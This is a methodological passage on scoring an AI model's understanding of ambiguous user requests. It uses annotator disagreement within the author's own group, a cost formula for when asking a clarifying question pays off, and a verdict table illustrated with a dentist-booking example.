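A serious objection to keeping the spread is that the person who wrote the request meant one thing, so if raters split on the meaning, some of them are wrong. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of political judgements, names the two positions. Weak perspectivism holds that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivism holds that several valid answers coexist. According to the study, the first suits factual questions and the second suits evaluations such as tone or toxicity. Treating a factual question as an evaluation risks modelling noise as if it were perspective.

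The objection is right about the verdict on understanding, because what a requester wanted is a factual question. If she has said what she meant, a reply that acts on another meaning fails, even if most of her group would have read the request that way. Tone is different, because what she meant when she wrote the request doesn't determine whether a reply sounds condescending. Tone scores should therefore keep the spread of opinion in her group.

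The spread is still useful for judging whether the model should have guessed. Suppose a user writes on Monday the 7th, "Book the dentist for next Friday." Six of ten people from her town take this to mean the 18th and four take it to mean the 11th. She meant the 11th. A model that books the 18th has misunderstood her, and one that books the 11th has understood her, though perhaps by luck. A model that asks which of the two dates she means has recognised a real ambiguity and should pass.

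Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how evenly readers split and on the cost of a mistake. If m is the share of readers who choose the most common reading, the model should ask when:

(1 − m) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a wrong booking wastes 20 minutes and a question takes half a minute, guessing wastes 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If 98% of readers agreed, guessing would waste 0.4 minutes on average, slightly less than the question takes. The formula uses readers' choices as a guide to what authors mean by those words. Records of what several people meant when they used the phrase would be a better guide.

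Readers who judge whether a message is ambiguous have to come from the author's own group. On a panel of South Africans and Americans, "just now" would look as ambiguous as "next Friday" because the two groups use it differently. Disagreement within the author's group, but not between groups, can therefore justify a clarifying question.

| Author's meaning | In-group raters | What decides the verdict | Asking which reading she meant |
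|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Agree with the author | The author's meaning | Fails |
| Known | Split between fair readings | The author's meaning, if the reply acts on one | Passes |
| Known | All read it differently | Neither; count the request separately | Not scored |
| Author accepts several readings | Agree or split | Any reading the author accepts | Fails if the readings need the same action |
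| Unknown | Agree | Their shared reading, provisionally | Fails |
| Unknown | Split between fair readings | Any reading that enough raters accept | Passes |

The third row covers slips such as typing "Tuesday" for "Thursday". No reader could have known what the author wanted, so the model's failure to do it isn't evidence of how well it understands her group. For the last row, the evaluator has to decide beforehand what share counts as "enough" and use the same share for every group. A threshold of 30% would accept both dates for the dentist, while a threshold of 50% would accept only the wrong one.

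Ambiguous requests can also produce a gap between groups that is unrelated to dialect. Suppose a model understands 95% of clear requests and 60% of ambiguous ones, whichever group writes them. If 5% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's are ambiguous to their own members, the model understands about 93% of group A's requests and 88% of group B's. The model does understand group B less often, but teaching it their vocabulary would not close the 5-point gap. Reporting clear and ambiguous requests separately would show that the model needs to ask more questions.
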